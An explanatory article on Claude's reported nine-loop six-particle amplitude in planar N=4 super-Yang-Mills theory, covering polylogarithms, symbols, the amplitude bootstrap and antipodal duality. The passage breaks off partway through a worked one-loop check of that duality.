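# Claude's nine-loop amplitude in N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory

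## What does a nine-loop amplitude describe?

On 25 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had computed the six-particle scattering amplitude of planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory at nine loops, one more than the previous record. Matt von Hippel (2026), a physicist turned science writer, described the result as a guest author for the company in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*. The month before, he had publicly challenged AI companies to solve a problem of this kind. 张 (2026) reports in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, written for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, that Lance Dixon of SLAC and Stanford University, whose group held the previous record, has independently checked the result.

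### Amplitudes and loops

Quantum theory predicts only the probabilities of the possible outcomes of a particle collision. Two colliding gluons, the particles that carry the strong force between quarks, might leave as two gluons or as four, with many possible directions and divisions of the energy. Physicists calculate the probability of each outcome from a formula called a *scattering amplitude*. The formula takes the momenta of all the incoming and outgoing particles and returns a complex number. The square of that number's size gives the probability. A six-particle amplitude covers, for example, two particles in and four out.

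Nobody can write down the full amplitude of a realistic theory in one go. Physicists expand it instead in powers of the coupling, the number that measures how strongly the particles interact:

A = A₀ + g² A₁ + g⁴ A₂ + g⁶ A₃ + …

The L-loop amplitude is the coefficient A_L. The nine-loop amplitude is therefore the single coefficient that multiplies g¹⁸, and the eight-loop amplitude is the one that multiplies g¹⁶.

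The word "loop" comes from Feynman diagrams, the traditional pictures of a collision, one for each way in which the incoming particles can turn into the outgoing ones. The diagrams for A₀ branch like trees, and conservation of momentum fixes the momentum on every line. Once some of the lines close into a loop, extra momentum can circulate around it in any amount, and all the possibilities have to go into the sum. That makes an integral over four variables, one for energy and three for momentum. Nine loops means thirty-six variables. (No particle literally runs around a track nine times. The number counts levels of quantum correction, as 韩 (2026), in *我国科学家借助新方法与AI，突破最大超对称杨–米尔斯理论高圈计算难关*, explains for readers of *China Science Daily*.)

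For real particles, most calculations stop at two or three loops because, as 张 notes, the work grows exponentially with each one. Each loop adds more diagrams, and the integrals mix masses and momenta in ways that often lead to functions nobody has studied. Higher loops are also less necessary. The strong coupling is roughly 0.1 at collider energies, so each term tends to be much smaller than the last, and two or three loops often make the prediction nearly as precise as the measurements. Someone who wants to predict an experiment therefore has little reason to calculate nine loops.

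### A theory of no real particles

The people who do want nine loops work on a different theory, called N=4 super-Yang-Mills. It extends Yang-Mills theory, which Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down in 1954 and which is the mathematical basis of the Standard Model of particle physics. One version of Yang-Mills theory describes gluons, which carry a kind of charge called colour that comes in three varieties in nature. N=4 super-Yang-Mills starts with the same gluons and adds as much supersymmetry as a theory without gravity can have. Supersymmetry exchanges particles of different spin, and "N=4" means there are four copies of it.

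The extra symmetry determines which other particles the theory contains. *Solving Scattering in N=4 Super-Yang-Mills Theory* (Arkani-Hamed, Dixon and colleagues, 2022) lists the full set: one gluon, four gluinos (partners of the gluon with half its spin) and six scalars, which have no spin. The gluon and each gluino have two spin directions, so there are 2 + 8 + 6 = 16 states. All are massless and carry colour in the same way as the gluon. Once the number of colours is chosen, a single coupling constant sets the strength of all their interactions.

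N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory does not describe the real world. It has no quarks, and it contains massless gluinos and massless coloured scalars, which nobody has ever seen. The real strong force grows stronger at low energy until it confines quarks and gluons inside protons. In N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory, the coupling stays the same at every energy, and protons would never form.

Physicists study N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory anyway because it is simpler than the theories that describe nature but similar enough to teach them about those theories. Arkani-Hamed and colleagues call the planar version the "hydrogen atom" of relativistic scattering, after the atom that students of quantum mechanics learn first, and they believe it has an exact solution. For gluons alone, with no loops, the theory's amplitudes are the same as those of the strong force. Computational methods first developed for the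 theory have since been used in precision calculations for colliders, but no experiment will test the nine-loop formula itself.

"Planar" refers to a further simplification. The theory is given N colours instead of three, and N is made very large while the product of N and the squared coupling stays fixed. Diagrams that can be drawn on a flat sheet without lines crossing then dominate, and the others shrink in proportion to 1/N². With N = 3 that factor would be one ninth, so the planar limit is fairly far from nature, but not absurdly far. The limit simplifies the amplitudes because the particles in each one have a fixed cyclic order, and only neighbours can group together to produce singularities.

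The theory also lets physicists calculate the same amplitude in more than one way. The loop expansion works when the coupling is weak. When the coupling is very strong, they can instead calculate the amplitude from the area of a minimal surface, like a soap film, in a curved space with an extra dimension. A third method works at any coupling, but as an expansion around configurations in which some particles travel nearly parallel to each other. Arkani-Hamed and colleagues include among their open questions how the weak-coupling description turns into the strong-coupling one as the coupling grows. Each further loop adds exact data at weak coupling.

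### Why six particles

The record concerns six particles rather than four because a hidden symmetry of the planar theory leaves almost nothing to find in the four-particle case. A little geometry is enough to see how this symmetry works.

The particles' momenta, drawn as arrows head to tail in their cyclic order, form a closed polygon because momentum is conserved. The polygon's corners are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and x₁₃² is the squared distance between corners 1 and 3, as relativity defines distance. A massless particle's momentum has zero length under that definition, so neighbouring corners are always at distance zero (x₁₂² = 0, x₂₃² = 0, and so on around the polygon).

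The hidden symmetry, *dual conformal symmetry*, acts on this polygon through shifts, rotations, changes of scale, and inversions, which turn space inside out. These transformations can change the distances between corners. The only combinations of distances they leave unchanged are *cross ratios*, fractions in which each corner appears as often in the numerator as in the denominator.

With four corners, only x₁₃² and x₂₄² differ from zero. They have no corner in common, so nothing can cancel and there is no cross ratio. With five corners there are five non-zero distances, and every attempt to balance them ends in a fraction equal to 1. With six corners there are nine distances and six corners to balance, which leaves three independent combinations:

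u = x₁₃² x₄₆² / (x₁₄² x₃₆²)

v = x₂₄² x₅₁² / (x₂₅² x₄₁²)

w = x₃₅² x₆₂² / (x₃₆² x₅₂²)

An n-particle amplitude depends on 3(n − 5) variables, five fewer than in a generic theory. With six particles, it depends on three variables instead of eight.

Amplitudes of massless particles contain infinities, however, which come from particles of vanishing energy and from particles that travel exactly parallel. These infinities break the symmetry slightly, in a way that physicists understand completely. In 2005 Zvi Bern, Lance Dixon and Vladimir Smirnov proposed a formula, now called BDS, that accounts for the infinities and the broken symmetry. Whatever the formula misses can then depend only on cross ratios. For four and five particles there are no cross ratios, so BDS gives the full amplitude, apart from some numbers that depend on the coupling and not on the momenta. Six is the smallest number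 of particles for which BDS leaves an unknown function of u, v and w, which appears at every loop order from two upwards.

Strictly, there are two such cases, because the amplitude also depends on the particles' *helicities*, the directions of their spin relative to their motion. By convention, physicists count every particle as outgoing. In this theory, an amplitude is zero if all the gluons have positive helicity, or all but one. The first nonzero amplitudes have two negative-helicity gluons and the rest positive, and are called *maximally helicity violating*, or MHV. Those with three negative-helicity gluons are called next-to-MHV, or NMHV. For six particles, amplitudes with four negative and two positive helicities are mirror images of MHV ones, and supersymmetry relates the amplitudes with gluinos and scalars to those with gluons, so MHV and NMHV cover every case.

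Claude's nine-loop result is for an MHV amplitude, which is the simpler class. In an MHV amplitude, the loop corrections amount to one function of u, v and w that multiplies the known loop-free amplitude. An NMHV amplitude contains several helicity structures, each multiplied by a function.

### Polylogarithms and weight

Loop integrals in theories like this one tend to produce functions that quickly become complicated. *An Eight Loop Amplitude via Antipodal Duality* (Dixon and Liu, 2023), which set the previous record, explains that the six-particle amplitude is one of a few known exceptions. At every order computed so far, the amplitude consists of *polylogarithms*, a family of functions that begins with the ordinary logarithm.

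The logarithm is itself an integral:

log x = ∫ dt/t, from 1 to x

Put a logarithm inside another integral of the same sort and the result is the dilogarithm:

Li₂(x) = −∫ log(1 − t) dt/t, from 0 to x

Integrating Li₂(t)/t from t = 0 to x gives Li₃(x), and so on. More general polylogarithms allow other simple denominators at each step. The number of nested integrations is the *weight*, so log x has weight 1 and Li₂(x) has weight 2. Weights add when functions multiply, so log x log y also has weight 2. Some constants have a weight too, because they are values of these functions. For example, Li₂(1) = π²/6 has weight 2, and Li₃(1), also written ζ(3) and approximately 1.202, has weight 3.

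An L-loop amplitude in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory has weight 2L. Nine loops therefore means weight 18, eighteen integrations one inside another.

Such formulas are enormous when written out in full. Dixon and Liu estimate that the number of standard polylogarithms needed grows about fivefold with each step in weight, so that seven loops might already require around a billion terms. Each loop adds two steps, so by the same rule of thumb nine loops would require some 600 billion. Specialists instead store each function through its derivatives, which are simpler functions, and store those through their own derivatives, down to plain logarithms.

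### The symbol

Working with derivatives leads to the *symbol*, a code that turns a polylogarithm into a sum of words. The recipe has one step, which the user repeats. Differentiate the function F. For a polylogarithm the answer always has the form

dF = Σ F^φ d log φ

where each φ is some simple expression in the variables, called a letter, and each F^φ is a polylogarithm of weight one lower. Write φ down as the last letter of a word. Then differentiate F^φ to find the letter before it, and carry on until only ordinary numbers remain.

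Take log x log y. Its derivative is log y · d log x + log x · d log y. The first piece ends in the letter x, and what remains, log y, supplies the letter y in front. The second piece works the other way around. With the customary sign ⊗ between letters, the symbol is

y ⊗ x + x ⊗ y

For Li₂(x) the derivative is −log(1 − x) · d log x, so the symbol is a single word with a minus sign:

−(1 − x) ⊗ x

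The number of letters in a word equals the weight. Letters behave like logarithms, so a product in any position splits into a sum: (xy) ⊗ z = x ⊗ z + y ⊗ z. This rule makes symbols useful for comparing polylogarithm formulas. Two formulas that look nothing alike may be equal, and proving it by hand can be very tedious, but after translating them into symbols we can compare them by collecting like terms.

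Something gets lost in translation, however. Leonhard Euler found in the eighteenth century that

Li₂(x) + Li₂(1 − x) + log x log(1 − x) = π²/6

The symbols of the three terms on the left are −(1 − x) ⊗ x, −x ⊗ (1 − x), and x ⊗ (1 − x) + (1 − x) ⊗ x, which add up to zero. The left-hand side itself equals π²/6, about 1.645, for every x between 0 and 1. This constant doesn't appear in the symbol because its derivative is zero.

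The symbol loses more than additive constants. For example, ζ(3) log x has weight 4 and varies with x, but differentiating it once leaves ζ(3) and differentiating again leaves zero, so the recipe never produces a four-letter word. A function of weight 18 can include ζ(3) times a whole function of weight 15, and that term would be missing from its symbol. Someone who has only the symbol of an amplitude knows most of its structure but cannot calculate its value for a given set of six momenta. That requires the complete function, which specialists call a *function-level* result.

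Recovering the missing part can take less work than the examples suggest. At eight loops, Dixon and Liu found remarkably few ambiguities in going from the symbol to the function, and a small amount of extra information about a limiting case settled most of them. The distinction between symbol and function still matters for saying who computed what at nine loops. Claude computed the MHV amplitude as a function. At almost the same time, Song He's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences obtained symbols for both MHV and NMHV, which 韩 reports need further information before they become functions.

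For the six-particle amplitude the letters come from a fixed alphabet of nine. Three are the cross ratios u, v and w themselves, and another three are what remains when each cross ratio is subtracted from 1. The last three, called y_u, y_v and y_w, contain a square root. The letter y_u is (u − z₊)/(u − z₋), where z± = ½(−1 + u + v + w ± √Δ) and Δ = (1 − u − v − w)² − 4uvw. The letters y_v and y_w follow the same pattern, with v and w in place of u. Reflecting the collision in a mirror does not change u, v and w but turns each y into 1/y, so these three letters distinguish left from right.

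Every word in the nine-loop symbol has eighteen letters from this list. That allows 9¹⁸ words, about 150 million billion, and the physics rules out nearly all of them. Claude found its answer using the *bootstrap*, a method that starts with everything that could appear and removes whatever breaks a known rule. The method depends heavily on a short alphabet. With seven particles the alphabet is considerably larger, and the work has not got nearly as far. *Heptagon Symbols at Five Loops and All-Loop Sequences* (2025) took the symbol of the seven-particle MHV amplitude to five loops.

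### Which record fell

According to 张, calculations reached three loops in 2011 and eight in 2023. *Six-Gluon amplitudes in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* (2019) reached seven loops for MHV and six for NMHV. Caron-Huot, Dixon and colleagues reviewed the methods behind that work in *The Steinmann Cluster Bootstrap for N=4 Super Yang-Mills Amplitudes* (2020). Von Hippel was one of those colleagues, so the challenge came from someone who had worked on the problem. The eight-loop record was three years old. An editorial note printed with 张's article gives its age as twelve years, which is how long it took to get from three loops to eight.

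Claude extended the complete six-particle MHV amplitude in the planar theory from eight loops to nine, as an integrated function of all three cross ratios. These qualifications are needed because the literature on N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory includes other results at higher loop orders. Physicists had the four-particle *integrand* at ten loops in 2016 and at twelve in 2025.

An integrand is the expression under the integral sign. The logarithm's integrand is 1/t, which is ordinary algebra, but integrating it gives a new kind of function. The same is true of amplitudes. A planar loop integrand is a ratio of polynomials in the particles' momenta and the loop momenta. Arkani-Hamed and colleagues describe how it is uniquely determined by a set of consistency conditions, one for each way of cutting a diagram into simpler amplitudes. Finding the integrand at twelve loops is a major combinatorial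 achievement, but it still requires forty-eight integrations to give the amplitude for any actual set of momenta.

For four particles, the BDS formula already gives the integrated amplitude's dependence on the momenta at every loop order. For six particles, the integrated function is not known in advance, and there is no general way to get it from the integrand. Calculating it directly at nine loops would mean doing thirty-six integrations and handling infinities along the way, and the result would contain polylogarithms of weight 18. The bootstrap looks for the integrated function directly, without using the integrand.

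## How does the bootstrap find an amplitude without Feynman diagrams?

The number of Feynman diagrams grows quickly. Two gluons scattering into four require 220 diagrams even without loops, according to McLeod (2023) in *An Antipodal Amplitude/Form Factor Duality*. Yet the answers can be surprisingly short. In 2009, Vittorio Del Duca, Claude Duhr and Vladimir Smirnov calculated the two-loop six-particle MHV amplitude from its integrals, and their formula filled seventeen pages. A year later, four other researchers used the symbol to shorten it to two lines.

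If the answer is so much simpler than the calculation, maybe it is easier to guess. McLeod (2020), in *Planar N=4 at High Loops and Large Multiplicity*, asks whether physicists can skip the integrals and just look for a function with all the properties that the amplitude should have. The bootstrap does this. For an L-loop amplitude, physicists first build a complete list of the functions F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on, of weight 2L, that could appear in it. Then they write down the ansatz

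A_L = c₁F₁ + c₂F₂ + c₃F₃ + …

where the c's are unknown rational numbers. Everything they know about the amplitude becomes an equation for the c's, and they solve the equations. The functions are known and the unknowns only multiply them, so the equations are linear, like the ones in school algebra but with many more unknowns.

Fitting a curve works similarly. Someone who assumes that a curve is a parabola, y = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x², can find it from three points without knowing what produced it. A fourth point tests that assumption.

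### One loop by hand

The one-loop amplitude has weight 2, so its symbol consists of two-letter words. With nine letters, there are 81 possible words. Physicists knew this amplitude long before the bootstrap, but it is a useful example because it can be worked out on paper and the calculation already uses most of the conditions.

It helps to change the alphabet first. Specialists replace the letters u, v, w, 1 − u, 1 − v and 1 − w with

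a = u/(vw), b = v/(wu), c = w/(uv)

m_u = (1 − u)/u, m_v = (1 − v)/v, m_w = (1 − w)/w

and keep y_u, y_v and y_w. Products of letters split into sums, so the two alphabets can express exactly the same symbols. The new one separates the three long diagonals of the momentum hexagon, x₁₄², x₂₅² and x₃₆². Each long diagonal is the squared total momentum of three neighbouring particles. Of the three, a contains only x₂₅², which belongs to particles 2, 3 and 4. Likewise b contains only x₃₆², for particles 3, 4 and 5, and c contains only x₁₄², for particles 1, 2 and 3.

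Many combinations of words are not the symbol of any function. For example, the single word u ⊗ v would have to come from a function F with dF = log u · d log v, which means ∂F/∂v = (log u)/v and ∂F/∂u = 0. Differentiating the first of these with respect to u gives 1/(uv), and differentiating the second with respect to v gives 0. No such F exists, because the two results would have to be equal. The sum u ⊗ v + v ⊗ u is allowed because it is the symbol of log u log v. The requirement that the order of differentiation make no difference is called *integrability*. For the nine-letter alphabet, it imposes 26 equations on the 81 two-letter words, which leaves 55 independent combinations, as Caron-Huot, Dixon and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Cosmic Galois Group and Extended Steinmann Relations for Planar N=4 SYM*.

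The next condition concerns the first letter of each word, which shows where the function has branch points. These are places like x = 0 for log x: a path that circles one and returns to its start ends on a different value of the function. In an amplitude, branch points mark the energies at which a group of neighbouring particles can come from real intermediate particles. With massless particles, this happens where one of the squared distances x_ij² is zero. Nothing of the kind happens at u = 1, so no word may begin with 1 − u. Only a, b and c can come first. Just nine of the 55 combinations pass, and they are the symbols of

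Li₂(1 − 1/u), log² a, log a log b

and the versions of these three with the variables exchanged.

Next, we impose the *Steinmann relations*, which express causality. Particles 2, 3 and 4 can emerge together from one intermediate state, and so can particles 3, 4 and 5, but these two groups overlap without either containing the other. The amplitude jumps across a branch cut belonging to the first group, and the relations forbid this jump from having its own branch cut belonging to the second. To find the symbol of a jump, we keep the words that begin with the relevant letter and delete that first letter. The relations therefore forbid words that start with a ⊗ b, or with any other two different letters from a, b and c. The symbol of log a log b is a ⊗ b + b ⊗ a, so the relations rule out this function, along with log b log c and log c log a, which leaves six functions.

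(There is a catch. The relations hold for the full amplitude, but physicists work with what is left after they divide out the infinities, and the BDS formula that they used for this has three-particle momenta in it. Dividing by BDS spoils the relations. They now divide by a trimmed version, called BDS-like, without those momenta.)

The ansatz now has six unknowns:

F = c₁ Li₂(1 − 1/u) + c₂ Li₂(1 − 1/v) + c₃ Li₂(1 − 1/w) + d₁ log² a + d₂ log² b + d₃ log² c

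Symmetry removes four of them. The MHV function is the same whichever particle is number 1, and whether the numbers run clockwise or anticlockwise around the hexagon. Renumbering the particles permutes u, v and w, so c₁ = c₂ = c₃ and d₁ = d₂ = d₃, which leaves only c and d. The function must also stay the same under mirror reflection, which turns every y into 1/y. This *parity* condition removes nothing at one loop, where no y's are left, but at higher loops it rules out functions whose words contain an odd number of y's.

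The last letter of each word controls the function's derivatives. Supersymmetry constrains these derivatives through the Q̄ ("Q-bar") equation, which forbids words ending in a, b or c in an MHV amplitude. The symbol of log² a is 2 a ⊗ a, which ends in a, so d = 0. The symbol of Li₂(1 − 1/u) is u ⊗ m_u, which is allowed.

To fix c, let two neighbouring particles become exactly parallel. This is the *collinear limit*. The two then act like a single particle, so the six-particle amplitude has to turn into the five-particle one, which the BDS formula gives exactly. In terms of the cross ratios, v goes to 0 and u + w goes to 1. The term Li₂(1 − 1/v) grows like −½ log² v, so the ansatz grows like −(c/2) log² v. The five-particle amplitude requires −½ log² v. Therefore c = 1, and the answer is

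F = Li₂(1 − 1/u) + Li₂(1 − 1/v) + Li₂(1 − 1/w)

This is the correct one-loop function, and we found it without drawing a diagram or doing a loop integral.

### Building the space at higher loops

At six loops the words have twelve letters, so there are about 280 billion possible words. Caron-Huot and colleagues build the functions one weight at a time instead of writing out all the words. They take every function of weight n, attach each of the nine letters to its end, and give each combination an unknown coefficient. Then they impose integrability and the Steinmann relations on the last two letters. The solutions are the functions of weight n + 1. Going from weight 1 to weight 2 involves 3 × 9 = 27 unknowns and gives the six functions above. Going from weight 12 to weight 13 involves 3,224 × 9, or about 29,000 unknowns.

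Imposing the Steinmann relations on every step is stricter than what we did at one loop. The original relations apply only to the first two letters of a word. But in the known amplitudes up to five loops, physicists noticed that no two different letters among a, b and c were next to each other anywhere in a word. They first reported this at a conference in 2017 and called the rule the *extended Steinmann relations*.

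Caron-Huot and colleagues give a physical argument for the rule, though not a proof. Going around a branch point leads to another version of the function, which differs from the original by a jump. The symbol of the jump has lost its first letter. If the Steinmann relations hold for every version reached this way, they still hold after any number of letters have been removed from the front, and so they apply to every neighbouring pair, since each pair eventually becomes the first two letters.

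The extended relations save a lot of work. The table shows how many independent symbols remain at each loop order as the rules get stricter. Question marks stand for counts that nobody had worked out by 2019.

| Rules imposed | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | 5 loops | 6 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrability and first letters | 9 | 75 | 643 | 5,897 | ? | ? |
| Also Steinmann | 6 | 29 | 134 | 562 | 2,192 | 8,240 |
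| Also extended Steinmann | 6 | 26 | 98 | 340 | 1,085 | 3,224 |

A complete function also needs the constants that its symbol drops. Many of these follow from the branch points. For example, a derivative may contain a term like G/(1 − u), which would blow up at u = 1, where the amplitude has to be smooth. G must therefore vanish there, which fixes the constant in G. Surprisingly few constants have to be added to the list as separate functions: ζ(4), ζ(6) and the higher even zeta values. Neither ζ(2) nor ζ(3) has to be added.

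With these constants, the two-loop list grows from 26 to 27, because ζ(4) has weight 4. The three-loop list grows from 98 to 105, because ζ(4) can multiply any of the six functions of weight 2, and ζ(6) can appear alone. From weight 8 upwards, a few symbols drop out because they don't correspond to any acceptable function.

Ordinary mathematical software (Maple and Mathematica) could solve the equations up to weight 11, but weights 12 and 13 needed more specialised programs. For weight 14, which is seven loops, the group wrote its own C++ code and built only the functions with allowed last letters. The code did its arithmetic modulo prime numbers because exact fractions can become extremely long during such a calculation, even when the final answer is simple.

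### The unknowns disappear

With the list of functions ready, the remaining conditions go to work on the ansatz. *Six-Gluon amplitudes in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* tracks the number of unknowns after each condition. These are the numbers for the MHV amplitude:

| Condition | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | 5 loops | 6 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete list of functions | 6 | 27 | 105 | 372 | 1,214 | about 3,692 |
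| Symmetry and parity | 2 | 7 | 22 | 66 | 197 | 567 |
| Last letters | 1 | 4 | 11 | 30 | 85 | 236 |
| Collinear limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Multi-Regge limit, leading terms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Multi-Regge limit, all terms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Near-collinear, first order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Near-collinear, second order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(From three loops on, there are also up to three unknowns in an overall constant that multiplies the amplitude. The same conditions fix these, and the table leaves them out.)

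The one-loop column is the calculation we just did. The six-loop column starts with about 3,692 unknowns, and the count is slightly uncertain because the group had not settled which symbols drop out at weight 12. Symmetry and parity cut the number to 567, and the rule for last letters cuts it to 236. The collinear limit is the most powerful condition and fixes all but six of those.

The next condition comes from the *multi-Regge limit*, in which particles collide at very high energy and the outgoing particles have very different speeds along the beam. The amplitude simplifies there to a series in powers of a large logarithm, and theorists have a formula for the coefficients at every loop order. The terms with the highest power of the logarithm are enough to reduce the number of unknowns from six to one.

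The other terms in the multi-Regge limit do not determine the last unknown. It multiplies a function that vanishes in both the collinear limit and the multi-Regge limit, so the amplitude could contain any multiple of this function and still satisfy both constraints. No such function exists at five loops or below. *Six-Gluon amplitudes in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* reports the same ambiguity at seven loops, again from a single function. The multi-Regge limit does completely determine the six-loop NMHV amplitude.

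To get the last coefficient, the group looked at particles that are nearly parallel instead of exactly parallel. This relies on a second description of the amplitude, in which the momentum hexagon is treated as the path of a charged particle. The amplitude then equals a quantity called a Wilson loop, which measures how the surrounding field responds to that path. A tube of field lines stretches across the hexagon, and small disturbances travel along it. When the particles are exactly parallel, the tube is undisturbed. Moving further from this collinear limit brings in more complicated disturbances, so the amplitude becomes a power series in the distance from the limit. Benjamin Basso, Amit Sever and Pedro Vieira worked out how to calculate the terms of this series at any coupling strength, as Dixon, Drummond and colleagues (2014) describe in *Bootstrapping six-gluon scattering in planar N=4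 super-Yang-Mills theory*.

The first-order term of the series still does not fix the coefficient of the remaining function. At second order, two gluon disturbances can bind together and travel as one, and the contribution of this bound state fixes the coefficient.

### From three loops to seven

Dixon, Drummond and Henn started the bootstrap in *Bootstrapping the three-loop hexagon* (2011). Their three-loop symbol contained two unknown numbers, which other physicists soon fixed with the supersymmetry equation that also gives the rule for last letters. *Hexagon functions and the three-loop remainder function* (2013) then went from the symbol to the complete function.

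Von Hippel joined the project in graduate school. In 2014 the collaboration reached four loops for MHV amplitudes, and Dixon and von Hippel's *Bootstrapping an NMHV amplitude through three loops* extended the method to the harder NMHV class. *Bootstrapping a Five-Loop Amplitude Using Steinmann Relations* (2016) added the Steinmann relations, which ruled out so many functions that the five-loop calculation no longer needed data from the near-collinear series. The extended Steinmann relations and the restrictions on constants followed, and in 2019 von Hippel and five colleagues reached seven loops for MHV and six for NMHV.

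The results grew quickly, from half a megabyte at three loops to 15 megabytes at four and 300 at five, according to von Hippel's post *Hexagon Functions V* on the blog 4gravitons. At six and seven loops, the group replaced that format with a simplified version, which still took up 80 megabytes.

Von Hippel also describes a mistake that the group nearly made. For several loop orders, a neat formula had connected each NMHV amplitude to the MHV amplitude one loop higher. Nobody could explain the formula, but it still worked at five loops, so the physicists assumed it was real and expected the six-loop answer to obey it. Everything continued to fit as they added conditions, until they went far enough into one of the limits and found a piece that did not. That piece came from the function that almost no test can detect, and it showed that the formula was wrong. They had another pattern that still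 worked, but von Hippel was now wary of trusting it.

### What the method takes for granted

This near miss matters because the bootstrap depends on patterns that nobody has proved. The biggest is the alphabet of nine letters, which physicists read off the two-loop amplitude and conjectured to be enough at every loop order, for both MHV and NMHV. If a tenth letter appeared at nine loops, the list of candidates would not contain the right answer. Physicists also assume that the amplitude consists entirely of polylogarithms of weight 2L.

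Independent evidence supports the alphabet. The *Landau equations* determine where Feynman integrals can become singular, and physicists can analyze them without doing the integrals. Such an analysis for all loop orders points to the same letters, as do direct calculations at low loop orders.

The extended Steinmann relations were first observed in amplitudes up to five loops, but they also have mathematical support. The nine letters belong to a cluster algebra, which sorts them into overlapping groups. James Drummond and colleagues proposed that two letters can be neighbours in a word only if they share a group. For six particles, this rule allows exactly as many combinations as the extended Steinmann relations do, at every length that Caron-Huot and colleagues compared. The restrictions on constants have less support. They follow from a conjectured symmetry that Caron-Huot and colleagues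 call the *cosmic Galois group*, and they acknowledge that the restrictions have no clear physical interpretation. The main evidence is that the amplitudes obey them through seven loops.

The formulas for the multi-Regge and near-collinear limits are inputs too. They come from integrability in a different sense, meaning that the disturbances on the tube have so many conserved quantities that theorists can solve their motion exactly.

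This method is convincing because there are far more equations than unknowns, as there are when we try to put a parabola through twenty points. If the list of functions were missing something that the amplitude needs, the equations would most likely have no solution. They had a solution at every loop order through seven. A missing piece could still escape detection if it vanished in every limit that anyone checks. The six-loop function shows that this worry is plausible, although that function was on the list all along and the group did catch it.

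The answers have also passed tests that were not used to find them. The three-loop NMHV amplitude of Dixon and von Hippel gave further terms of the near-collinear series and the multi-Regge limit to one order more than they had put in, so others could compare both with separate calculations. The group also examined the MHV amplitude through seven loops at a special arrangement of the momenta in which the hexagon crosses itself. The amplitude becomes infinite there in the way that earlier work had predicted.

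The most direct test of the bootstrap is to do the integrals. In 2024 Johannes Henn, one of the three physicists who had started the bootstrap, and several colleagues did this at three loops for the three-particle form factor, a close relative of the six-particle amplitude. Other physicists had already bootstrapped this form factor, and the two methods gave the same function. That is good evidence that the approach works, but the form factor is a simpler quantity with only two variables, and the test was at three loops instead of nine.

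## How was eight loops reached, and why was nine hard?

Lance Dixon and Yu-Ting (Andy) Liu reached eight loops in 2023. They started from a simpler quantity, already known to eight loops, instead of bootstrapping the six-particle amplitude from scratch. An unexplained relation turns this quantity into the amplitude for certain special momenta, and they used that result to find the amplitude for other momenta.

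### A simpler problem with three particles

The simpler quantity is a *form factor*. It resembles an amplitude, except that an operator, representing some outside influence, produces the particles, which here are three gluons. The closest real process is the decay of a Higgs boson into three gluons. The Higgs boson acts on gluons mainly through a loop of top quarks. Dixon (2025), in *Another 8 Loop Form Factor in Planar N=4 SYM*, points out that top quarks are heavy enough for this loop to behave almost like a single point. Physicists can therefore replace the loop with an operator, and N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory contains a very similar one.

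When the number of colours is large, the form factor matches the highest-weight part of the strong-force calculation through three loops, according to Dixon and Li's *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* (2026).

The gluons' momenta p₁, p₂ and p₃ add up to the operator's momentum q, and the form factor depends on the ratios

U = (p₁ + p₂)²/q², V = (p₂ + p₃)²/q², W = (p₃ + p₁)²/q²

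The capitals keep these apart from the amplitude's u, v and w. Because the gluons are massless, U + V + W = 1, so there are only two independent variables instead of three. There are also only six letters instead of nine:

A = U/(VW), B = V/(WU), C = W/(UV)

M_U = (1 − U)/U, M_V = (1 − V)/V, M_W = (1 − W)/W

The form factor's six letters have the same form as the amplitude's letters a, b, c, m_u, m_v and m_w. The form factor has no counterpart to the amplitude's other three letters, the y's. At eight loops, six letters allow about 2.8 trillion words, and nine letters allow more than 650 times as many.

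Dixon, Gürdoğan and colleagues calculated this form factor at six, seven and eight loops in *Bootstrapping a Stress-Tensor Form Factor through Eight Loops* (2022). Every word has to start with A, B or C because of where the branch points are. In the results up to five loops, A never appeared next to M_U, and M_U never appeared next to M_V. The other letters followed the same pattern. The group assumed these rules would continue, added a rule about triplets of letters, and used the near-collinear series to fix the remaining coefficients.

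The rules about neighbours look like the extended Steinmann relations, but those relations come from overlapping groups of three particles, which a form factor with only three particles doesn't have. Dixon recalls that this "mystified us for a while".

### Reading the words backwards

The resemblance made sense once the group had finished the form factor and compared it with the six-particle amplitude. Dixon, Gürdoğan and colleagues (2021), in *Folding Amplitudes into Form Factors*, announced a relation that they called *antipodal duality*:

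amplitude(u, v, w) = S[form factor(U, V, W)]

Here S is the *antipode*, an operation that reverses the letters of every word:

S(x₁ ⊗ x₂ ⊗ … ⊗ x_m) = (−1)^m x_m ⊗ … ⊗ x₂ ⊗ x₁

An L-loop word has 2L letters, so the sign is always positive. The variables change too:

u = VW/((1 − V)(1 − W))

v = WU/((1 − W)(1 − U))

w = UV/((1 − U)(1 − V))

For example, U = V = W = 1/3 gives u = v = w = 1/4. The form factor has only two independent variables, so these formulas reach only a two-dimensional surface in the amplitude's three-dimensional space. On this surface Δ, the expression under the square root in the y letters, is zero, and y_u, y_v and y_w all equal 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so every word containing a y drops out, and the amplitude also has six letters left. Physicists call this surface the *parity-preserving surface*. All the momenta there lie in a three-dimensional slice of spacetime,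 so reflecting the collision in a mirror makes no difference.

Substituting the new variables into the letters' definitions gives m_u = U/(VW), which is A, and a = ((1 − U)/U)², which is M_U². So A becomes m_u, and M_U becomes √a. The other letters follow the same pattern.

We can test the duality at one loop. The form factor is

2 Li₂(1 − 1/U) + 2 Li₂(1 − 1/V) + 2 Li₂(1 − 1/W)

and its symbol is 2 U ⊗ M_U + 2 V ⊗ M_V + 2 W ⊗ M_W. Since BC = 1/U², the first term equals −B ⊗ M_U − C ⊗ M_U. Doing the same with the others gives six words:

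−(B ⊗ M_U + C ⊗ M_U + C ⊗ M_V + A ⊗ M_V + A ⊗ M_W + B ⊗ M_W)

Reverse each word:

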